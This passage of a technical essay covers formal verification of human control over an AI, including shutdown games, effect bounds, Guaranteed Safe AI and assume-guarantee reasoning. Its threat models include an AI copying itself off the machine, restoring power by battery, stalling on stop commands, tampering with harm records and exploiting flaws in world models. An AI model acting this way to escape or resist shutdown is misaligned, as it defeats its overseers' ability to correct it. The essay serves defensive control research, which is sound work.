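The modeller can also reduce infinitely many human actions to a finite number. Two human actions that leave open the same set of next states can force the same outcomes, so the modeller can keep one action for each set and drop the rest. Three states have seven non-empty subsets, so a three-state model needs at most seven human actions in each state. Each AI column assigns one of the three states to each human action, so there are at most 3⁷ = 2,187 different columns.

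This can reduce an infinite table to two rows and two columns, as in the number game of Mogavero and colleagues, where the next state depends on whether the first player's number is at most the second's. No two numbers have the same row or column. But if the human is the first player, only two of their options matter: the lowest number, which is always at most the AI's, and some higher number, which leaves both results open. Against these two, the AI's infinitely many numbers form only two distinct columns. The smaller table preserves exactly what the human can force, but it overstates what the AI can force. In it, the AI can guarantee that the human's number is at most its own, which is impossible in the original game because there is no largest natural number.

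When a game has infinitely many states, whether a finite abstraction is good enough depends on the goal. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that if a safety claim is true in an infinite turn-based game, some finite abstraction of the game is enough to prove it. One such claim is that the human can keep the system within reach forever. They group states that satisfy the same parts of the formula expressing the claim. Finding these groups may require the answers the modeller is looking for, so the theorem does not provide a practical way to build the abstraction.

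A modeller cannot verify some true "eventually" claims with any finite grouping. Suppose that after the human presses the button, shutdown takes a finite number of rounds with no upper limit, and the number remaining falls by one each round. The system always stops, but any division of these states into finitely many groups has a group that contains arbitrarily long countdowns. A long enough countdown from that group must pass through some group twice, and in the abstraction the system may repeat that loop forever. The verdict on ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off is therefore unknown in that group, however finely the modeller divides the states. For systems without competing players, De Alfaro and colleagues point to a remedy by Dams and Namjoshi that adds fairness constraints to exclude such loops. A modeller can also avoid the problem by establishing a maximum shutdown time.

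### When the human cannot tell states apart

When we split the group by whether the cable is connected, we assumed that the human's strategy could depend on the connection. This didn't matter in the example, because pressing is the only useful action either way. But in general, people can't choose different actions in situations that look the same to them.

ATL claims about agents with partial information and perfect memory are undecidable in general, but Belardinelli and colleagues use abstraction to settle some of them. They merge any two states that some member of the coalition cannot distinguish, and then merge groups that overlap. The coalition then always knows which group it is in, so an ordinary model checker can handle the resulting model. If the verdict is unknown, the procedure looks for a group to split. It may separate two states only if the coalition can tell from its own previous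 actions which one it has reached.

The paper's example has two trains and a controller at a junction, each of which chooses left or right. The controller and the first train form the coalition. The first train cannot see what the second chose, and the controller cannot always tell which of the trains agreed with it. Merging reduces eight states to five groups, one of which contains four states. The controller and the first train have both chosen left in two of those states and right in the other two. The claim to check is that the coalition can agree on left and confirm this before returning to the start. Its verdict is at first unknown because the large group mixes the two directions. Both coalition members remember their own choice, so the procedure splits the group into left and right, and the verdict becomes true.

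For their main tests, Belardinelli and colleagues generated 7,000 random models by adding states and transitions to the train example. They had started with completely random models, but most of those needed no refinement. In these tests the running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. They also compared their method with an earlier one that limits how many steps the agents can remember. The test case was an election in which someone tries to coerce the voters, and the claim was that the voters together can avoid punishment. The times are in seconds, and the last column gives the range for memory limits from 7 to 13 steps:

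| Voters | Waiting steps | Abstraction | Limited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 135.3 | 2.8 to 18.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 139.1 | 3.2 to 18.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 143.6 | no result in two hours |
| 3 | 6 | 3,508.4 | 7.7 to 1,503.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3,762.5 | 7.7 to 1,042.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,915.1 | no result in two hours |

Whenever both methods reached a verdict, they agreed that the claim was false. With eight waiting steps, the shortest memory limit gave no definite verdict. Adding waiting steps hardly affected the abstraction method, but adding a third voter made it take about 26 times as long, partly because the tool lists every transition explicitly. The comparison provides little evidence about refinement, since the first abstraction settled every case without a split. The train example and a modified version of the election needed a split. Even with refinement, the procedure may end with "unknown".

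What a verdict from this method means depends on which definition of ability it uses. Suppose that only one of two identical off switches has a working cable, and the human doesn't know which. Whichever one works, pressing it turns the system off in the next step. Under the definition that Belardinelli and colleagues adopt, a strategy has to succeed only from the actual state, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off is true even though the human would have to guess. Guaranteeing that the human can turn the system off requires the stricter definition, under which a single strategy must succeed from every state that the human cannot distinguish from the actual one. Belardinelli and colleagues expect their method to need only minor changes to use the stricter definition.

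Their results also require every ability claim in a formula to have the same coalition. This excludes formulas about what the AI can do to the human's options, such as ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ eventually not ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off. *Abstraction for Model Checking MIS over ATL* avoids this restriction by using a separate abstraction for each ability claim, but people have to design the groupings by hand.

### Actions missing from both models

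Every soundness theorem in this section relates one model to another. If we can prove in the small file-sorting model that the human can switch the system off, the same is true in the detailed model, which has 202 million transitions. The proof carries over to the actual machine only if the detailed model describes it accurately enough, and comparing the two models can't test that.

Suppose the real AI can copy itself to another computer, but the detailed model lists only the 101 ways to sort between 0 and 100 files. No rule for grouping those actions will produce a group for copying itself. The two models still pass the test for alternating simulation, and the verdict is still "true". The size of the detailed model may even make the guarantee look more trustworthy than it is.

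An "unknown" verdict means that the modeller has merged states that differ in some relevant way, so it is not a sign of a missing action either. Refinement recovers such differences from the detailed model and cannot recover any that the model lacks.

A "false" verdict is more robust than a "true" one. If a human guarantee is false in the detailed model, then by monotonicity, adding AI actions that the modeller left out cannot make it true, provided that the model already includes all of the human's actions. A "true" verdict extends only to AI actions whose effects the small model already covers. Applying it to a real system therefore requires showing that the small model also covers the effects of actions nobody has listed.

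## Over-approximating what an unlisted AI action can do

A modeller who cannot list the AI's actions can still use an effect bound, which limits the parts of the state that any AI action can change. In the model, the AI can set those parts to any values, and only the human can change the others. If the bound is true, the model is an over-approximation because it includes every effect the real AI can have, including those of actions nobody has thought of.

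### Four variables and three bounds

The shutdown model's three states have no parts, so an effect bound needs a finer model. Suppose that a state consists of four yes/no variables:

- **power**: the original machine has power;
- **copy**: a copy of the AI exists on another computer;
- **network**: the machine's network connection is up;
- **log**: the record of the AI's activity is intact.

This gives 2⁴ = 16 states. At the start, the power is on, there is no copy, the network is up and the log is intact. The human can press the button, which cuts the power, or wait, which changes nothing. The goal is to have no power and no copy. An AI effect is a choice of values for all the variables inside the bound:

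| The AI can change | Possible effects | What the human can guarantee by pressing |
|---|---|---|
| **network, log** | 4 | no power and no copy |
| **network, log, copy** | 8 | no power |
| **all four, and its change to the power prevails** | 16 | only what is true in all 16 states |

With the tightest bound, pressing cuts the power and nobody can create a copy, so the goal holds in all four possible next states. If the AI can also change "copy", there are eight possible next states, and the goal fails in the four that contain a copy. If the AI can also restore the power in the same round, for instance by switching to a battery, pressing and waiting can each lead to any of the 16 states.

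The last row depends on whether the human's or the AI's change to the power prevails. If pressing the switch overrides anything the AI does, the human can guarantee "no power" even when all four variables are in the bound. The modeller has to find out from the design of the switch which change prevails.

A real AI action may also have different effects depending on what the human does. For example, the AI might take the network down only if the human presses. If we count such reactions, an AI that can change the network and the log has 4 × 4 = 16 possible columns. Four effects are still enough to prove a human guarantee, because alternating simulation only requires that, for each human action and each real reply, some effect in the model has the same result.

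The modeller can also work backwards from the guarantee to the loosest bound that preserves it. There are 16 ways to choose which of the four variables the AI can change. If its changes to the power prevail, the goal is secure in the four cases that exclude both "power" and "copy". The loosest of these is "network and log", and by monotonicity the guarantee also holds under the three tighter bounds. An engineer then has to show that no AI action can keep the power on when the human presses and that none can create a copy, but doesn't need to know what the actions are.

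### Bounds that depend on the state

A list of variables is a crude bound because it allows every combination of changes in every round. If the engineer can show that a copy can leave only through the network, the model can let the AI change "copy" only in rounds that begin with the network up. If an AI with no power and no copy cannot change anything, the modeller has to write that into the model too, or the modelled AI could go on acting after the shutdown.

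Suppose the AI can change the network and the log freely, but cannot change the power and can create a copy only if the network is already up. If the network is down at the start, the human can press the button at once and guarantee that there is no power and no copy from then on. If the human waits one round, this guarantee is lost, because the AI may bring the network up in that round and create a copy in the next, while the human is pressing the button. Under the simpler bound "network, log, copy", the human could not guarantee the goal from any state in which the power is on. The more detailed bound makes a guarantee possible, but someone has to show that there is no other way out, such as a wireless card or a visitor with a memory stick.

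### Soundness against usefulness

A tight bound gives the human a strong guarantee, but that guarantee is vacuous if the real AI can do more than the bound allows. Adding a variable can make a false bound true, but it can never strengthen the guarantee, and a loose bound may leave the human nothing worth guaranteeing. In the example, adding two variables reduces what the human can guarantee from the full goal to nothing.

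Better modelling sometimes helps, as it did with the network condition. But if the real AI can create a copy while the human is pressing the button, pressing doesn't secure the goal, so no sound method will prove that it does. The engineer then has to change the machine. Removing the wireless card, for example, may make a false bound true without any change to the model.

Control engineers have long accepted this trade-off. They often model outside influences as a bounded disturbance, which may take any value within a limit. Suppose a drone hovers near a target on a line. In each round, the controller can move it by up to U metres and the wind by up to W metres. If the drone starts a round at position x relative to the target, and the controller moves it by u and the wind by w, its next position is x + u + w. The controller must choose a u that works for every w, which is the same order of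 choices as in an ability claim.

Suppose the drone has to stay within K metres of the target. When it is K metres away, the controller must bring it to within K − W metres so that the worst gust cannot push it out. This is possible exactly when W is no greater than either U or K. If U is 2 and W is 1, the controller can keep the drone within one metre forever. If W is 3 instead, the worst wind pushes the drone at least a metre farther away each round, so no controller can keep it within any fixed distance.

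An engineer can estimate W from weather records because the wind's strength does not depend on how much damage it would do. An AI's past behavior is weaker evidence, since the AI may act differently when someone tries to switch it off. An effect bound on an AI therefore has to be based mainly on how the machine and its surroundings are built.

### The omnipotence test

The loosest bound on an unlisted action allows it to bring about any outcome. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. Humans can't guarantee anything non-trivial under this assumption, so any remaining safety has to come from what the AI would choose to do. The AI passes the test if it would still avoid catastrophe, for example by pausing to ask its users.

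Yudkowsky would treat a failure as a bug even if nobody expects the AI to become so powerful. He argues that if NASA engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make its engines explode, they would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a century. He objects to any design whose safety depends on guesses about what the AI cannot know or do. One example is a pause button for programmers who watch for unexpected gains in the AI's power, which works only if the gains are slow enough for them to react. He would prefer an AI that detects such gains itself and stops until someone approves them.

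He still thinks effect bounds are useful as a second line of defence. Designers who have built an AI that does not seek outside contact might also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. The cage would have to work only against an AI with realistic powers.

A system can pass the omnipotence test even if no human can guarantee a safe outcome, and it can fail even if a human can. An AI that would never copy itself may be safe even if nobody could stop it. A hostile program on a sealed machine fails the test, though the human may still be able to switch it off. The test is hard to apply because nobody can give a real system unlimited power and watch what happens. Predicting its choices would require knowing its goals, which current methods do not reliably reveal.

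A commenter on Arbital objected to extending the test to systems with many parts, where one part might become all-powerful while the others did not. He did not find the argument compelling where people can say fairly precisely how large a difference in power is safe. The reply was that a good design would detect too large a difference and shut down. The objection is reasonable where such a limit is well established, and effect bounds are reasonable under the same condition.

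### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for applying this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

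In the shutdown example, the concurrent game structure is the world model, the formula is the specification and the model checker is the verifier. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate these effects conservatively. Most of the dispute about the proposal is over how often this is feasible.

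Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 has no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, using stricter models for its hardware than for its dealings with people.

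One proposal is to model people nondeterministically. The world model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the specification against every behaviour in the set. In a concurrent game structure, this means leaving the person outside the coalition and listing everything they might do.

They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. The error rate also has to hold for the steps the AI actually takes. An AI that searches for plans that do well in the model may favour the steps where the model is wrong.

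*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, or rules for choosing actions, such that one scores higher in the model and the other scores higher in reality. The paper proves that if policies may change over time in any way, and their scores vary both in the model and in reality, then the model is exploitable unless both sets of scores put all policies in exactly the same order. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker form of exploitation cannot occur.

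This is a serious problem for learned simulators, whose developers usually judge them by how well they predict. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. The theorem is less of a problem for a conservative model, which only has to include everything that might really happen and doesn't have to rank policies correctly.

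### Whether useful bounds exist for physics, software and people

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only the program's internal behaviour, so it could not guarantee the landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues that a world model doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

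Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This helps only if people check them. In the four-variable example, a good threat modeller would also think of the power and the copy. But the calculation also shows that the network and the log don't affect the goal under that bound, which is harder to see without a proof when a system has hundreds of variables.

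DNA synthesis machines have become a test case for bounds on the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds says Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring such machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody yet knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the whole body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

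Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered that he and Tegmark assume a list of safe sequences, which a biosafety board might approve, and had not proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. Engineers would only have to ensure that the machine makes nothing outside the list. More generally, he argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, rather than try to verify whatever already exists. This is a fairly convincing effect bound on the machine, but the proof does not cover whether the approved sequences are harmless, which the board must still judge.

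Nora Ammann, another co-author, defends a bolder bound. She argues that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. For example, it can include the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. She similarly suggests that a virus cannot infect a person unless one of its proteins can interact with a surface protein on human cells in a way that lets the virus in. A machine could reject every sequence that might make this possible, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

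This bound may not be true. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check that considers only proteins could miss them. Biologists could add sugars to the check, but the example shows that a cautious-sounding bound can leave out a known route. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

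Software is more promising, because engineers can define every input a program accepts and prove what it does with each one. Bounding what a program can do to other software is much harder. A sequence of ordinary requests may trigger an unknown flaw in a remote server, and no proof about the program would reveal this unless the model included the server. For the shutdown button, "copy" is therefore hard to bound while the machine is online, and it is easier to show that nothing can leave the machine.

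An AI's actions are hardest to bound when their effects depend on people. Suppose the AI can send messages to a technician who could carry a copy out of the building. If the modeller assumes that the technician will never do this, the bound is tight but may be false. If the modeller instead uses nondeterminism to allow the technician to do anything a person in that job could do, the bound includes "copy" again and the guarantee is lost. The modeller can avoid relying on the technician's judgement by removing the means, for example by banning storage devices from the room.

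Another option is to limit what the AI can communicate. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple proposes giving a contained AI only problems with a single correct answer, with enough tiebreaking rules to leave no room for a hidden message. The AI then has one binary choice, to give that answer or decline. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate about 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. By that estimate, the restriction makes the AI much less useful, because it excludes most economic activity.

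Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative for the problems that matter. He complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite AI in general to argue that it is necessary. Ammann partly agrees, and thinks the approach suits domains such as power grids and supply chains but not chatbots. They therefore disagree less about what engineers can bound than about how much of the risk lies in those domains. Neither Omohundro nor Ammann has produced a bound that is both credible and tight for an AI that can write freely to people and use the internet.

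### Using several candidate models

A modeller who is unsure which bound is true can keep several world models and require the guarantee to hold in all of them. Checking each model separately is not enough, because the human may need a different action in each and not know which model is right. In the earlier example with a button and a mains switch, suppose the AI can jam the button in one candidate model and switch to a battery in the other. The human can secure "off" in each model, but no single action works in both.

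The correct check is whether a single strategy succeeds in every candidate model. In a one-round game, the modeller can check this by combining the AI's actions from all the models into one list. Over several rounds, the strategy can depend on which model is true only if the human could have found out.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes safe policy improvement, a machine learning method with the same structure. The method keeps a set of world models that fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. Delgrange says that it needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to general settings. In his example of what can go wrong, a delivery robot finds a rarely used shortcut, and its world model predicts that the route is safe because the data include no forklift traffic there.

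Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn the idea into a bound on risk. They start with a set of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and update the probabilities as data arrive. Before each action, the method works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
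3. Find the highest risk of harm that any of the remaining theories assigns to the action.
4. Reject the action if that risk is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the true theory is in the set and has prior probability p. If α is smaller than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the calculated risk is never lower than the true risk, however long the process runs.

This caution limited the reward an agent collected in the paper's experiment. The agent had up to 25 rounds to choose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. There were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so for 95 per cent confidence the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In 10,000 runs at each setting, the method rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so the agent rarely caused an explosion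 but collected little reward. When α was near 1, the method rarely rejected anything and the agent often caused an explosion. The paper's first listed open problem is how to limit excessive caution.

The theorem also assumes that the true theory is in the set. If it is missing and the data are independent samples, the probability moves towards the theories that predict the data best. Those theories may still be wrong about anything not in the data, such as what an AI does when someone first presses the shutdown button.

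Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories, one about when harm occurs and another about when the system records harm. While the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the data do not favour either. With a small enough α, the method is likely to keep both and can treat tampering with the records as a danger, but only if somebody has included the theory that mentions tampering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has the same limitation. Its guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, and its theorems do not establish whether those data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards.

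### The research programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI is a British attempt to put these ideas into practice, with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the organisers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

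The plan has changed since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that he had cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Ammann, who took over as director in 2026, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

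Effect bounds are easiest to defend in cybersecurity. HACMS, an earlier American programme, used formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, in real systems such as a manned helicopter, and these components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The stated reasons for the change of focus were the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, so the change does not show that wider bounds are impossible. But it means that the current programme will produce less evidence about physical systems than planned.

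In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said the approach would have had to be ready by then to be the main defence against dangerous superintelligence. He still considers it technically feasible for narrow uses where people can reliably check the specification. The programme's work on world models was mostly theory then, and he expected useful tools for areas such as power grids and aerospace by the end of 2027.

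Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. In the four-variable example, a computer can immediately prove that if the AI can change only the network and the log, pressing the button secures the goal. Someone still has to examine the machine, its connections and the people around it to find out whether the AI can change anything else.

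## Assume-guarantee reasoning and checking its assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning separates proving that the button in the four-variable example works under an effect bound from finding out whether that bound is true. Computer scientists have developed it since the 1970s to verify one part of a program without examining everything that runs alongside it.

### The rule and its two premises

Let G be the goal the humans want to secure and A an assumption about the AI. The basic rule has two premises:

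1. The AI satisfies A, whatever its surroundings do.
2. The humans have a strategy that secures G against anything that satisfies A.

If both premises are true, the humans can secure G against the AI by using the strategy from premise 2. That strategy succeeds against everything A allows, and A allows everything the AI can do.

To check premise 2, a model checker replaces the AI with the most permissive component that satisfies the assumption A. For an effect bound, this component is the over-approximation described earlier. The assumption can also restrict behaviour over time, such as by limiting the AI to sending one megabyte an hour.

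The words "whatever its surroundings do" are essential because an AI that respects the limit on ordinary days but exceeds it when someone presses the button does not satisfy A. A record of the AI's behavior on ordinary days therefore supports only a weaker premise, which isn't enough to prove the conclusion.

Dividing the proof saves work when a component changes. After an update to the AI, engineers have to recheck premise 1, but premise 2 still holds because it refers to A rather than to the AI itself. If they replace the button, they have to recheck premise 2. If A forbids more, premise 2 becomes easier to prove but premise 1 becomes harder.

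The rule does not find missing AI actions. If an unlisted action violates A, premise 1 is false and the guarantee is vacuous. But the rule gives the modeller a definite claim about one component, which others can try to refute without reading the rest of the proof.

### Dividing a goal among several people

Several people may have to cooperate to stop an AI, and each may see only part of what is happening. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) presents two rules for verifying what such teams can achieve. It models each agent as a module that has its own variables and reads some variables of other modules. An agent's strategy can depend only on its own module's states. The agents do not have to move simultaneously, so the rules exclude claims that use the "next" operator.

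An assumption is also a module, with some of its states marked. It accepts only sequences that visit marked states infinitely often, so it can express that something keeps happening.

The first rule gives each member of the coalition a local goal and an assumption about its surroundings. It then requires two checks for each member:

- The member has a strategy for its local goal when the assumption takes the place of the rest of the system.
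- The modules near the member satisfy the assumption.

A module is "near" a member if a chain of at most k links connects them, where two modules are linked if one reads the other's variables. If all the checks succeed, the coalition can secure all the local goals together, with each member following its own strategy.

Suppose one operator controls the power switch and another guards the network cable, which starts unplugged. They want the power to go off eventually and no copy of the AI ever to exist elsewhere. The first operator's local goal is to turn the power off, assuming that the AI cannot restore it. The second operator's local goal is to prevent copies, assuming that a copy can leave only through the cable and that only this operator can plug the cable in. Proving that either operator can achieve their local goal does not require describing the other's equipment.

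Some joint goals cannot be split into parts that each agent can secure alone. In an example from Mikulski and colleagues, two trains share a tunnel, and a signal is red, green for train 1 or green for train 2. Together the trains can ensure that each enters the tunnel infinitely often. After passing through, each returns to the entrance only while the signal is green for the other, so they take turns. But train 1 cannot secure its own turns alone, because the signal may keep turning green for train 2 instead. No true assumption about the controller and train 2 rules this out, so the first rule cannot prove that the trains can achieve their joint goal, even though they can.

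The rule can prove that the signal turns green for each train infinitely often, with each train guaranteeing the other's green light. This works because both trains can read the signal, whereas neither module contains the other train's position.

The second rule handles the harder claim by dividing the coalition into groups. For each group, the modeller proves that its members can secure their goals together, under an assumption about the group's surroundings. Some division always works if the original claim is true, because the whole coalition can form one group. But with only one group, the modeller still has to solve the original problem, so Mikulski and colleagues call this completeness "rather weak".

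Both rules are sound whether or not the agents remember their past states. For teams with perfect memory, the first rule replaces the undecidable general problem with decidable checks on individual agents. If those checks fail, the team may still have a strategy.

### Running times

In one experiment, robots carry packages from a production line to a storage area. The claim to check was that they can keep every robot's energy above zero until at least one package arrives. The researchers guessed that the first robot could deliver a package alone, so they checked whether it can eventually deliver one and whether each of the others can keep its energy above zero forever. If these simpler claims are all true, so is the original. If one is false, the original may still be true, and someone has to find a better way to split it into simpler claims.

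With three robots, three locations and an initial energy level of 3, the whole model did not fit in memory, but the divided check took 58 seconds. With four robots, two locations and an energy level of 2, even the divided check ran out of time. In another experiment, the researchers used the second rule because the robots had to work in pairs. A search for strategies took 0.36 seconds with six robots and ran out of time with eight. The whole model already did not fit in memory with four.

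Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga (2022), in *STV+AGR*, present a tool that can also generate assumptions automatically. It combines the modules near an agent and hides all their variables except those the agent reads. They tested it on an election with a coercer who can punish voters. The claim was that the first voter can ensure she is never punished unless she has voted for candidate 1. The times are in seconds, for a method that approximates the answer and may be inconclusive, though it reached a verdict in every completed run here:

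| Voters | States in the whole model | States with assume-guarantee | Time for the whole model | Time with assume-guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 161 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 12,167 | 1,127 | 0.8 | under 0.1 |
| 4 | about 279,000 | 7,889 | out of memory | 0.8 |
| 5 | out of memory | about 55,200 | out of memory | 11 |

Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, ran the same election on a server with 991 gigabytes of memory. Checking the whole model took 30 seconds with four voters and exceeded the two-hour limit with five. The assume-guarantee method took 135 seconds with six voters and exceeded the limit with seven.

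Each additional voter multiplies the size of the whole model by 23 and the size of the assume-guarantee model by 7, so the method slows exponential growth but does not end it. The election also did not test how well people can divide a goal, because the coalition had only one member.

An automatically generated assumption covers only the behavior included in the module it was generated from. The coercer's module lets him punish a voter or refrain. If a real coercer could also alter a ballot, the generated assumption would omit that action because the module does. For an AI, the tool can show that the AI's module satisfies A, but whether the real AI satisfies A has to be shown separately.

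### Assumptions that support each other

In both rules, the checker compares each assumption directly with every behaviour of the neighbouring modules. This check can be too strict, because a neighbour may satisfy the assumption only if other modules satisfy an assumption in return. However, proving each of two components' guarantees by assuming the other can lead to false conclusions.

Suppose a lock prevents the AI from changing the button's software, and that software keeps the lock engaged. An engineer proves that the lock holds if the software is intact, and that the software is intact if the lock holds. Both statements are also true when the lock is open and the AI has replaced the software, so they do not show that either component works.

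Adding time can make the argument valid. Suppose the engineer proves that if the software has been intact through any given round, the lock holds in the next, and that if the lock has held through any given round, the software is intact in the next. Then if both work in the first round, both work in every later round. The argument assumes that both work in the first round, so someone still has to inspect them before the system starts.

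Claims that something eventually happens need more than this. Suppose the human will press the button once the AI has saved its work, and the AI will save its work once the human has pressed the button. Each will eventually act if the other does, but both can wait forever, so the system never stops. To break the circle, one of them must act without waiting for the other, for instance when a timer runs out.

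### Satisfying "A implies G" by making A fail

A modeller may be tempted to put the assumption inside the formula and ask whether the human can secure "if A, then G". This can be true for the wrong reason. Suppose the human stops the AI by sending it a message, and the AI can obey or stall. The human can also cut the message channel:

| | AI obeys | AI stalls |
|---|---|---|
| **Human sends "stop"** | off, channel up | running, channel up |
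| **Human cuts the channel** | running, channel down | running, channel down |

Let A be "the channel is up" and G be "the system is off". The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next (A → G) is true because the human can cut the channel. A is then false in the next state, so A → G is true there even though the system is still running. The human cannot guarantee that the system turns off, because the AI may stall.

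The modeller can detect this problem by checking whether the AI has an action that makes A true whatever the human does. Here it does not, because the human controls the channel. When the AI has such an action, the human cannot secure "if A, then G" just by making A fail, because A holds whenever the AI takes that action. The human's action must then bring about G.

A better assumption for this example is that the AI obeys every stop message, since obeying depends only on the AI's own choice. The modeller can then delete the column "AI stalls", and the human can secure "off" by sending the message. In the basic rule, A likewise limits the AI's options before the humans look for a strategy. Someone must still show that the real AI obeys.

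### Proofs about software

Proofs about the software around an AI can provide some evidence for premise 1. Suppose the AI can send files to the computer that controls the shutdown button. One assumption might be that no file can make a program on that computer corrupt its own memory, an error that attackers can use to run their own code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem that makes such evidence easier to obtain. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Experts used to need years for this kind of verification, which made it impractical for most software. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

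Anthropic started with a set of fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to look for crashes. It expressed the expected result of each test as a property that the compiled program should have for every input up to a size limit, and Claude wrote the formal proofs. Testing every possible input is infeasible, since an input just under 64 megabytes has about 500 million bits. The proof checker Rocq verified each proof, so users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning.

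The theorems apply under specific conditions:

- The input is smaller than 64 megabytes and enters through one of 239 specified entry points.
- The program is a single-threaded, self-contained file compiled for RISC-V, a processor design.
- Linux behaves as in the model, and the program has a fixed memory budget.

Under these conditions, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The theorem does not cover larger files, a second thread or a different processor. Engineers can enforce some of the conditions, for example by rejecting large files before the library reads them. Claude also patched bugs in the code, so anyone who relies on a proof has to run the version it covers.

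Even when every condition holds, the theorems do not rule out bugs other than memory errors. A library might read a valid file containing the command "disable the button" and pass the command on. The shutdown guarantee would then fail without any memory error. The proof supports only the assumption about memory errors, so the engineer needs a separate argument about which commands the computer accepts.

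A more ambitious project, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), proved what a program achieves as well as which errors it avoids. It used AI agents to verify the main software library of the messaging service Signal, establishing properties such as authentication for the library's unmodified machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. The proof checker Lean checked the proof, but people have to judge whether the 26,000 lines specify the right properties and describe the real processor accurately.

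Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, and they welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. In their view, as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

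### Assumptions about cryptography

The command to stop or restart a system may travel over a network that the AI can reach. Engineers can prevent forged commands by requiring a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. They then assume that the AI cannot forge a signature without the key.

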